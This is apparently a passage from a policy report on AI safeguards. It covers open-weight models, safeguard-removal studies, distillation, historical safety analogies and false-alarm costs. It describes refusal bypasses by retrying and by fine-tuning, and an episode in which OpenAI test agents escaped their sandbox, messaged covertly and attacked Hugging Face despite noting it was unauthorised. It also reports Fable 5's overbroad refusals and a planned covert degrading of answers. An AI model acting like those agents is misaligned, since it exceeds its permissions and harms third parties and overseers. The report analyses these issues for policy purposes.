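Repairing a safeguard within a month removes most of the additional risk. The safeguard therefore doesn't have to be perfect if the company can recover quickly, which supports Anthropic's aim of catching bypasses before many people use them. Anthropic has promised round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses, and immediate work on the most severe ones. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit bypasses of Fable. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how AI companies could borrow such methods from cybersecurity, where researchers routinely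 report flaws to the people who can fix them.

A fix for a bypass can fail, or a later update can undo it, so OpenAI retests GPT-6 Astra against bypasses found in earlier rounds of testing. This can show that old weaknesses remain fixed, but new attacks have to be tested separately.

The table understates the risk if a shared bypass attracts more attackers. If the rate of attempts rises tenfold during a seven-day failure, the expected number of incidents is about 0.2, roughly double the figure without common failures. A secret bypass may last much longer than a week, because nobody reports it and the developer has to detect it from usage patterns. An attacker who spreads the work across several accounts or uses the bypass only once may leave little to detect.

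The value of quick repair also depends on the size of the harm. At $10 million per incident, a common failure that lasted all year would raise the expected yearly loss from $1 million to $5.95 million. That is still far below the $50 million benefit in the opening example, so release would be worthwhile even without quick repair. At $1 trillion per incident, repairing every common failure within a day would still leave an expected yearly loss of about $101 billion. The developer also cannot take back instructions that an attacker has already copied. If someone could cause a catastrophe with a single answer from the model, the developer would have to block that answer the first time.

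## Do safeguards stay attached to the technology?

A developer can repair a safeguard quickly only while it still controls the model. A safeguard that works well at release can protect nobody a year later, because by then people can get the same capability without it. A user may remove the safeguard from a copy, a thief may steal the technology, a rival may build an equivalent without the safeguard, or the maker may withdraw the safeguard. Anyone judging a technology by its residual risk therefore needs to estimate how long a safeguard will last as well as how well it works.

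### Hosted models and open weights

Suppose two companies release equally capable models with the same refusal training and the same classifier. One company hosts its model, so every request passes through the classifier on the company's own computers. The other publishes its model's weights, and because the classifier is a separate program, anyone can run the model without it. The refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it with further training.

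In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. That same month, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their guardrails, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The count shows that removing safeguards is common, though not how capable the models were.

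The opening example shows how much the two judgements can differ. With a hosted model whose developer repairs any common failure within 30 days, the expected number of incidents was about 0.14 a year. If the developer instead publishes the weights, someone posts a copy without safeguards after a month, and every attacker uses that copy from then on, the expected number rises to about 9.2 in the first year and 10 in each later year.

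If each incident does $10 million of damage, the hosted model causes an expected loss of about $1.4 million a year, far below its benefit of $50 million. The open model's expected loss is $100 million a year, so publishing the weights would be worthwhile only if openness at least doubled the benefit or each incident did less than about $5 million of damage.

Openness does have benefits, since people can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and study how it functions, and the developer can't take it away. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This is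 a good reason to publish models whose misuse would do limited harm, but a weaker reason to publish one that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because defenders could get such a model through trusted access.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

If users can remove anything a developer adds at the end of training, the developer might do better to keep the dangerous knowledge out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

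The filter worked in up to two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. More than 90% of documents passed this check, which took almost no computing. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

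O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They discarded questions that other models could answer just by comparing the choices. On a harder version that didn't show the choices together, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge appeared unharmed.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, or further training, the finished models. Earlier safeguards for open models had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The researchers also tested models that had undergone "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly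 undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer with the question, because the filtered models used it about as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods worked better together, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. That reduces the danger for simple facts, but less so if a model can explain a paper that its reader wouldn't otherwise understand.

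The attack was also small, taking about 17 hours on two chips, whereas a state or a rich criminal group could use thousands of times as much computing. The models were far smaller than the best open ones, and knowing the answers to biology questions is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The experiment therefore shows that filtering withstands small-scale tampering for much longer than other safeguards do, but not that it would stop a well-funded attacker.

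### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered a well-funded attacker before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Other developers had often reported how frequently an open model refused harmful requests, a measure of little use for a model that users can alter.

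The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and on searching the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions.

| Area | Result after the hostile training |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | Slightly better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test, worse on the others; below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
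| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal to o3, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity puzzles | Little or no improvement, and still below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No success without hints |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the level at which its framework requires strong safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High either, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered model with other open models and found that the release added little to what people could already download.

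OpenAI thus based its decision on what the model could do once its safeguards were removed. For a model with open weights, the residual risk soon approaches the inherent risk, so a developer that wants to publish the weights has to show that the inherent risk is acceptable.

The tests could have missed some of the danger because Wallace and colleagues had little specialised training data, used simple tools and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But their comparison with rival models probably overstated how much of an advance gpt-oss was, because they gave those models no hostile training.

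OpenAI's results on filtering were less encouraging than those of O'Brien and colleagues. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. One possible explanation is that a large model can learn a subject from half the usual material. If so, a filter has to remove nearly everything on a subject to make a difference, which would also remove more knowledge that legitimate users want.

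Wallace and colleagues also warned that small steps between open models can add up. They expected that even small open models might one day reach High, and then they could no longer justify a release in the same way.

### Chinese open models in 2026

A year later, on 14 August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much more capable hacking model. It waited two weeks to publish the weights while it strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners early access. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of turning flaws into attacks. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people used or changed the model.

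Z.ai wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The company also wrote that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all the improvement came from later training. Axios reports that this training included practice on hacking tasks. Filtering the text used in the first stage of training would not have removed a skill the model learned through later practice. The filtering method in *Deep Ignorance* therefore suits factual knowledge, such as knowledge of pathogens, better than hacking.

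By November, several Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Security researchers had also found that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

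Reducing a capability protects an open model better than adding refusals, as long as the capability stays reduced. Testers could check whether it does by training the published models on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. With GLM-5.3, Z.ai more than doubled its model's scores on tests of exploiting flaws without changing the base model, which gives some reason to doubt that the reduction would last. A skilled attacker might restore some of what Tencent and Moonshot removed, though few attackers have Z.ai's staff and computing power.

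The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models did not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Review before release matters most for these models, since nobody can correct a mistake afterwards.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Even if no one removed safeguards or stole models, the safeguards on the best closed model would protect people only until someone released an equally capable model without them. Researchers estimate how long that takes by comparing the release date of a new open model with the date when the best closed models reached the same level.

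The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests of ability, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

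| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

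These figures don't show a clear trend. The general gap widened slightly between Epoch AI's two measurements, while AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months in 2025, had narrowed. The newsletter Interconnects criticises both CAISI's and Epoch AI's methods because they test every model in the same simple setup, without the software tools that some models learned to use in training. A single test can also mislead. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known flaws, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leaders in cyber ability across several tests.

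If that gap holds, an open model would match the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about March or April 2027. OpenAI's safeguards on Astra would then have delayed wide access to those abilities by roughly half a year. But AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that the best closed models made in April 2026, so the delay could be longer.

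Half a year is long enough for a company to use a closed model to find and repair flaws in its own software, but too short to replace old equipment in every hospital. Repairs can also help attackers if they become public before users receive them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had created working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying its security fixes. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

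A closed model's safeguards prevent less harm once an equally capable open model exists, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework. But the closed model's successor will usually be more capable, and its safeguards will again protect against misuse of capabilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

### Theft and distillation

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets its full capability without the classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the developer's computers. The thief can also train away the refusals, as a user of an open model can. For this reason, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies treat protecting the weights as a safeguard in its own right. The danger to the public depends on who stole the model. A government that keeps it secret may use it for espionage, while a criminal who posts it online makes it available to anyone, even though the developer never chose to release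 it.

A developer can distill a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. The developer opens customer accounts, sends the rival's model a large number of questions, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The copy is imperfect and the developer needs a good model to start from, but this can be much cheaper than discovering everything independently.

A model trained on another model's answers doesn't necessarily inherit the original's safeguards. If the original refuses to help with weapons, the new model won't learn weapon-making from its answers. But it can still learn programming and planning from thousands of harmless answers, and those skills are also useful in a cyberattack. The new model's developer decides whether to train it to refuse anything.

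When Fable 5's classifiers detect a distillation request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so the copier collects only examples of Opus-level work. A limit on distillation is harder to enforce than a ban on weapons advice, because each question in a distillation campaign can be one that an honest customer might ask. The developer has to notice the pattern across many requests, which a copier can spread over many accounts.

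It is hard to know how much distillation shortens the open models' delay. A company that trains on a rival's answers has little reason to admit it, and open developers also have talented researchers whose work may explain some of their progress. If distillation shortens the delay a lot, a developer that releases a guarded model to the public also helps others build unguarded ones, and should count that among the risks of release.

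### Locks on nuclear weapons

Older technologies show that a safeguard can last for decades under the right conditions. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and American officials worried that someone might seize one or use it without authority. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that these weapons be fitted with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Engineers built later versions deep into the weapon, and some of these disable it after too many wrong attempts.

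These locks have several advantages over safeguards on an open AI model. The government that wanted the lock also built the weapon, guarded it and could inspect or improve it at any time. A thief would have one weapon, no spares to practise on and little time before soldiers came looking for it. Someone with an open model can make as many copies as they like and work on them in secret for years.

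A permissive action link protects only the weapon it is fitted to. A country that builds its own bomb decides whether to fit one, just as a company that catches up with Anthropic decides whether to use classifiers. But nuclear rivals take many years to catch up, partly because bomb material is hard to produce.

### Fertiliser that can become a bomb

Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that can also be the main ingredient of a large bomb. Governments and manufacturers have tried to sell it in forms that farmers can use but bomb-makers cannot. In the 1970s the British authorities restricted the stronger fertiliser in Northern Ireland, which left farmers with a version diluted with limestone, but the Irish Republican Army learned to make bombs from the diluted version.

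After a bomb made with ammonium nitrate fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, a committee of the US National Research Council studied whether an additive could stop the fertiliser from exploding. It reported in 1998 that it had found none that was both practical and reliable.

As with denatured plutonium, the dangerous ingredient was still there, and the buyer could work on the product in private. Dilution did make bomb-making slower and harder, which may have stopped some less skilled people. The European Union now also restricts sales of concentrated ammonium nitrate to the general public, while farmers can still buy it. This is a form of trusted access, which relies on sellers checking who their customers are rather than on a determined buyer being unable to remove the additive.

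### DJI's flight limits

The Chinese drone maker DJI itself removed a safeguard that, from 2013, had used satellite positioning to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* (2021) explains that pilots with a verified account could lift the block themselves in some zones, but needed DJI's special permission in the most restricted ones.

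On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced the restricted zones in the United States with warnings. The app still alerts pilots near these areas but no longer stops them from flying there, even over nuclear power plants or wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

DJI (2025) argued that it had introduced the blocks when drones were new and there were few rules for flying them. Aviation authorities had since mapped the forbidden areas and could enforce the rules more easily through Remote ID, a system by which drones broadcast their identity. The company said the change returned control to operators, who bear final responsibility for their flights.

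This reasoning has some merit, because Remote ID can help the authorities find the reckless pilot of any brand of drone, whereas DJI's blocks covered only its own products. But identifying a pilot doesn't keep the drone away from an aircraft, and the international standard for machine safety ranks warnings as the weakest kind of protection. A careless pilot whom the block would have stopped can now keep flying despite the warning.

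DJI removed this safeguard itself through an app update, so pilots did not have to defeat it. It could do this because it had added the blocks voluntarily and kept control of the software after selling the drones. A company that hosts an AI model has at least as much control over its classifiers. It can strengthen them for every user overnight, and it can weaken them just as quickly unless a law or contract prevents it.

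## What safeguards cost, and where the harm goes instead

A safeguard can work as its designer intended for years without reducing the total harm. The people it stops may turn to something more dangerous, and the people it protects may become less careful. The safeguard may also block so many harmless uses that the technology does much less good. Economists have studied the painkiller OxyContin closely because its maker added a safeguard that worked, and deaths from another drug then rose sharply.

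### A pill that was harder to crush

Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. Each pill held a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, and released it over 12 hours. Anyone who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once, which gave a more intense high and a greater risk of addiction and fatal overdose. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed it as prescribed got the same pain relief as before.

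The new pill did deter abuse. In national surveys, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, although people could still swallow too many pills and some found ways to defeat the new formula. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after more than a decade with little change.

Governments were also changing other drug policies around 2010, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the new pill caused the rise. Alpert, Powell and Pacula therefore compared US states in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its heroin deaths. From 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in the states where misuse had been higher. By 2013, a state one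 standard deviation above the average in earlier misuse had about 0.57 extra heroin deaths per 100,000, on a baseline of about one.

The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimated that it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill, which would make the pill responsible for as much as 80% of the increase. That figure is an extrapolation, because it depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

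They also tested other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, so a broad crackdown on opioids was unlikely to be the cause. Differences in heroin prices and in the severity of the recession did not explain the rise either. The result also held when they excluded Florida, where the authorities were closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids freely.

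In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) looked for the month when trends in oxycodone use and heroin deaths changed. They found that oxycodone use stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids tracked by the US Drug Enforcement Administration showed a similar downturn that quarter. They concluded that for every death from other opioids that the reformulated pill prevented, one person died from heroin.

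The exception was states where people had used a lot of oxycodone but heroin was scarce. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids fell there, though this result was less clear once data from 2013 onwards were included. If it is right, the safeguard saved lives only where people had no easy substitute.

### How much switching cancels the benefit

Rough figures from Evans and colleagues show why even limited switching can undo such a safeguard. They estimate that 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. If everyone who gives up painkillers either stops taking drugs or switches to heroin, deaths rise once the share switching exceeds:

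0.15% ÷ 0.5% = 30%

Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that group had moved to heroin. The sample is small and may not represent other users, but 70% is far above the break-even point.

For AI, the substitute is usually weaker than the product with the safeguard. If Fable 5 refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can turn to an open model that trails the best closed ones by several months, and will probably get less help. But the developer can't monitor the criminal's requests to that other model. A developer that counts only the requests it blocks can't tell how much harm it has prevented and how much has moved to a model it can't observe.

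### The dispute over West Virginia

Some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. A review that Alpert and colleagues discuss points out that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010, but that earlier rise doesn't explain why deaths accelerated sharply just after the change.

Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied West Virginia, where most of the opioid tablets shipped were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone rather than OxyContin. Total shipments peaked in the third quarter of 2011, a year after Purdue changed its OxyContin pill. They tested which of these two dates better explained when heroin and fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, began to account for a growing share of opioid deaths. The peak in shipments fitted better, by a small but meaningful margin on a standard statistical measure.

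Their study covers one state and compares two dates only a year apart. West Virginia may also have been unusual. Alpert and colleagues had already repeated their analysis without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, and their estimate fell only slightly. So falling shipments may have mattered more in West Virginia, and the new pill more elsewhere. Under either explanation, people moved to illegal drugs when a legal supply became harder to get or abuse.

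### Fentanyl and the longer term

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states until 2017 and found that the new pill had increased overdose deaths, although supporters could hope it would eventually save lives by preventing new addictions. That year, a state one standard deviation above the average in earlier OxyContin misuse had 4.7 extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people from all drugs combined.

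Most of the additional deaths involved synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl. Powell and Pacula think the new pill expanded the illegal market, and that dealers met the demand by mixing cheap fentanyl into heroin and other drugs. Cocaine deaths also rose more in the exposed states, but hardly at all once the researchers left out deaths that also involved a synthetic opioid. More people also entered heroin treatment for the first time, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in new addictions.

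Over seven years, the states may have come to differ in ways the researchers did not measure, so the delayed effects are hard to attribute to one change. But these effects still weaken the case for accepting short-term harm from the pill in return for a long-term gain. Evans and colleagues did expect some long-term benefit, but estimated it at only about 120 fewer deaths a year.

This doesn't mean Purdue should have kept selling the easily crushed pill. Alpert and colleagues argue for treating addiction, which reduces demand for all opioids. Fewer people might have turned to heroin if treatment had been easy to get when the old pill disappeared. The safeguard lowered the residual risk of OxyContin itself, but regulators also needed to plan for the people who had depended on the old version.

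### Whether safety makes people careless

A safeguard might also lead the people it protects to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. He estimated that this cancelled almost all the benefit of the safety rules. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

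Later evidence on seat belts was more encouraging. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used US data on how many people wore belts before and after states made them compulsory, and found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. Belts could have made drivers more reckless and so led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this.

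Their result makes it unlikely that risk compensation always cancels a safeguard's benefit. But a company that builds a safeguard so that it can release a product is acting deliberately, so its behaviour is much more likely to change than that of a driver who puts on a belt out of habit and may not think about it again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that without a very broad biology filter, the company would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. The filter reduced the risk of each request but also allowed millions of requests to begin sooner. Whether the release was a good decision depends on both effects.

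### The safety margin in Fable 5

Anthropic was able to release Fable 5 early partly because it was willing to inconvenience its customers. A classifier gives each request something like a score for how suspicious it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. With a lower threshold, the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set a very low threshold for Fable 5 to create its wide safety margin.

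The filter affected biologists most, because it caught almost all of their questions at launch. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint says Fable refused to answer a user's question about mitochondria, a topic in school textbooks. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, couldn't get an answer even to "hello", perhaps because his earlier chats had covered biology.

Anthropic argues that harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began with toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can present dangerous work as ordinary research. That is a good reason to block some expert questions, but it hardly justifies blocking questions about mitochondria. Anthropic blocked those because it had not yet built a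 classifier that could reliably tell harmless questions from dangerous ones.

Security work suffered as well. Defenders search for software flaws every day, but Anthropic knowingly blocked these searches because attackers need the same skill. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* reports that a wrongly blocked request still used up part of a customer's allowance, and Fable cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8.

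Anthropic narrowed the margin in August 2026 by rewriting the rules that define harmful biology, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Doctors and students benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

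Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that improvement came from a rule change that lets users look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. The change helps defenders, but it isn't evidence that the classifier has become better at recognising harmful requests. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed under the same rules.

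### The limits Anthropic hid

Users got a notice when Fable's classifiers flagged a question about biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic planned to restrict, without telling anyone, Fable's help with building cutting-edge AI, such as designing the systems used to train large models. If Fable detected such a request, it would still answer, but less well than it could.

The plan appeared in the 319-page system card. Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, quotes the passage. It lists methods such as altering the user's request or steering the model's internal calculations. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company said the restriction would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms, which already forbade using Claude to develop competing models.

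Researchers noticed within hours, and even people who usually support Anthropic's safety work objected. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company reversed the policy the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Fable would now tell users when it restricted such a request.

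Hiding a safeguard has one advantage, because an attacker who sees no refusal gets no clue about how to rephrase a request. But it harms honest users much more than a visible safeguard does. A programmer who sees a notice can try another tool, but without one may build on a deliberately weakened answer. Hidden limits also spoil independent testing, since an evaluator who gets a poor result can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard weakened the answer. Outsiders can check developers' safety claims only if the developers tell them which safeguards were active during a test.

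Making the limit visible ended the deception but did not resolve the conflict of interest. An editorial comment in *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding customers to use Windows to write programs that compete with Microsoft's. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for AI research. If the danger is that AI research will move too fast, a limit that exempts the leading company addresses only part of it.

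### Ten thousand false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in 100 is correct.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how often the classifier flags harmless requests:

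| Share of harmless requests flagged | False alarms | True alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 99 | 50% |

A company that closed an account after every flag would, at the 1% rate, punish about 100 honest users for each malicious one. Passing the request to a weaker model instead does less damage when the flag is wrong. Adding a second classifier also helps. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, checking all 10,098 flagged requests would leave about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones.

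Whether the false alarms are worth it depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents. In the opening example, 1% of attempts succeed without a safeguard, and each success does $10 million of damage, so stopping one attempt saves $100,000 on average. If every harmful request is a separate attempt, the 99 true alarms save $9.9 million. If each false alarm wastes $5 of someone's time, the 9,999 false alarms cost about $50,000, far less than the damage prevented.

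A wider safety margin is harder to justify. If it caught 99.9% of harmful requests instead of 99%, but flagged 2% of harmless ones instead of 1%, it would stop 0.9 more attempts on average. That would prevent $90,000 of expected loss and waste another $50,000 of people's time. At $10 per false alarm, it would cost more than it saved. But if a successful attempt did $1 trillion of damage, the same margin would prevent $9 billion of expected loss. So a developer can reasonably block far more harmless questions about dangerous viruses than about petty fraud.

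Adding up small costs in this way hides who bears them. A 1% false alarm rate might mean that every user loses one request in 100, or that one user in 100 can't work at all. Fable's early biology filter was closer to the second case, because most programmers and writers rarely triggered it but biologists did constantly. The loss to a biologist may also be much greater than $5, since a delay in medical research can delay a treatment.

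### Trusted access and who decides

Trusted access is meant for people in this position. It lets a virologist do work that the public filter blocks. It could also make it more acceptable for a company to block almost all advanced virology in the public filter, since the people who need it would have another way to get it.

Anthropic now runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets professionals use several of its models with looser limits on biology. It worked with the US government to develop an access programme for Fable 5.1's biology capabilities. Project Glasswing had already done something similar for cybersecurity.

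If a company's vetting misses a malicious applicant, or a criminal steals an approved user's account, the attacker gets a version with fewer defences. Stricter vetting reduces that danger but is more likely to exclude students, independent researchers and small hospitals that can't easily prove who they are. Some critics of Glasswing made a similar complaint, that only very rich organisations get the best models and everyone else has to use weaker ones. Gizmodo adds that a shortage of computing power may have been as important as safety in limiting access to Mythos, in which case the company would have had to turn many customers away even with perfect vetting.

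Unutmaz made a more basic objection when he told the Wall Street Journal it was a "nightmare scenario" that one company could decide which questions people may ask. The objection is most serious where the company gains from refusing, as with research on competing AI models. It is weaker in biology, where Anthropic loses paying customers when it blocks their work. Even there, an honest researcher who is refused deserves a reason and a chance to appeal to someone outside the company.

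Letting a government decide would reduce the commercial conflict of interest but create others. When the Commerce Department decided in June 2026 who could regain access to Mythos 5, it began with American organisations, so foreign defenders had to wait whatever their merits.

Opioids were also subject to a kind of trusted access, since patients could legally get OxyContin only through a doctor. In the 2000s Florida let doctors prescribe drugs and sell them from their offices, so a doctor who refused a patient also lost a sale. By 2010 the state had more than 900 pain clinics, and Evans and colleagues cite a finding that 98 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices were in Florida. An AI company that earns money from each approved user has a similar incentive to approve too many, which is a good reason to have someone else audit its decisions.

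Buyers travelled to Florida from as far away as Ohio and Kentucky because doctors nearer home were stricter. If several AI companies run their own access schemes, a researcher wrongly rejected by one can apply to another, but so can a criminal, unless the companies share information about applicants they have rejected.

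## Dangers that a filter on users does not reach

Vetting and classifiers deal with people who ask for something harmful. Even if a company vetted every user perfectly, a model could still do harm that none of them wanted. Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to find a missing report. If the agent breaks into another company's server to look for it, a classifier that checks requests won't prevent the break-in, because the request was harmless.

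A classifier that also checks the model's actions might stop the break-in. But developers often turn these classifiers off in their own tests to see what the model can do without them. A model can also cause harm before release, while the company is training it or its staff are using it, and safeguards added at release come too late to prevent that harm.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The agents' task was to exploit flaws in practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

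The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. The agents also found ways to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but continued.

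The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

No filter on users could have prevented this, because the people who set the test were authorised to do so. The relevant safeguards were the barriers around the agents and the staff watching them, and both failed. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these signs were, and testing resumed after repairs. The intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not issue an alert until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face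 breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

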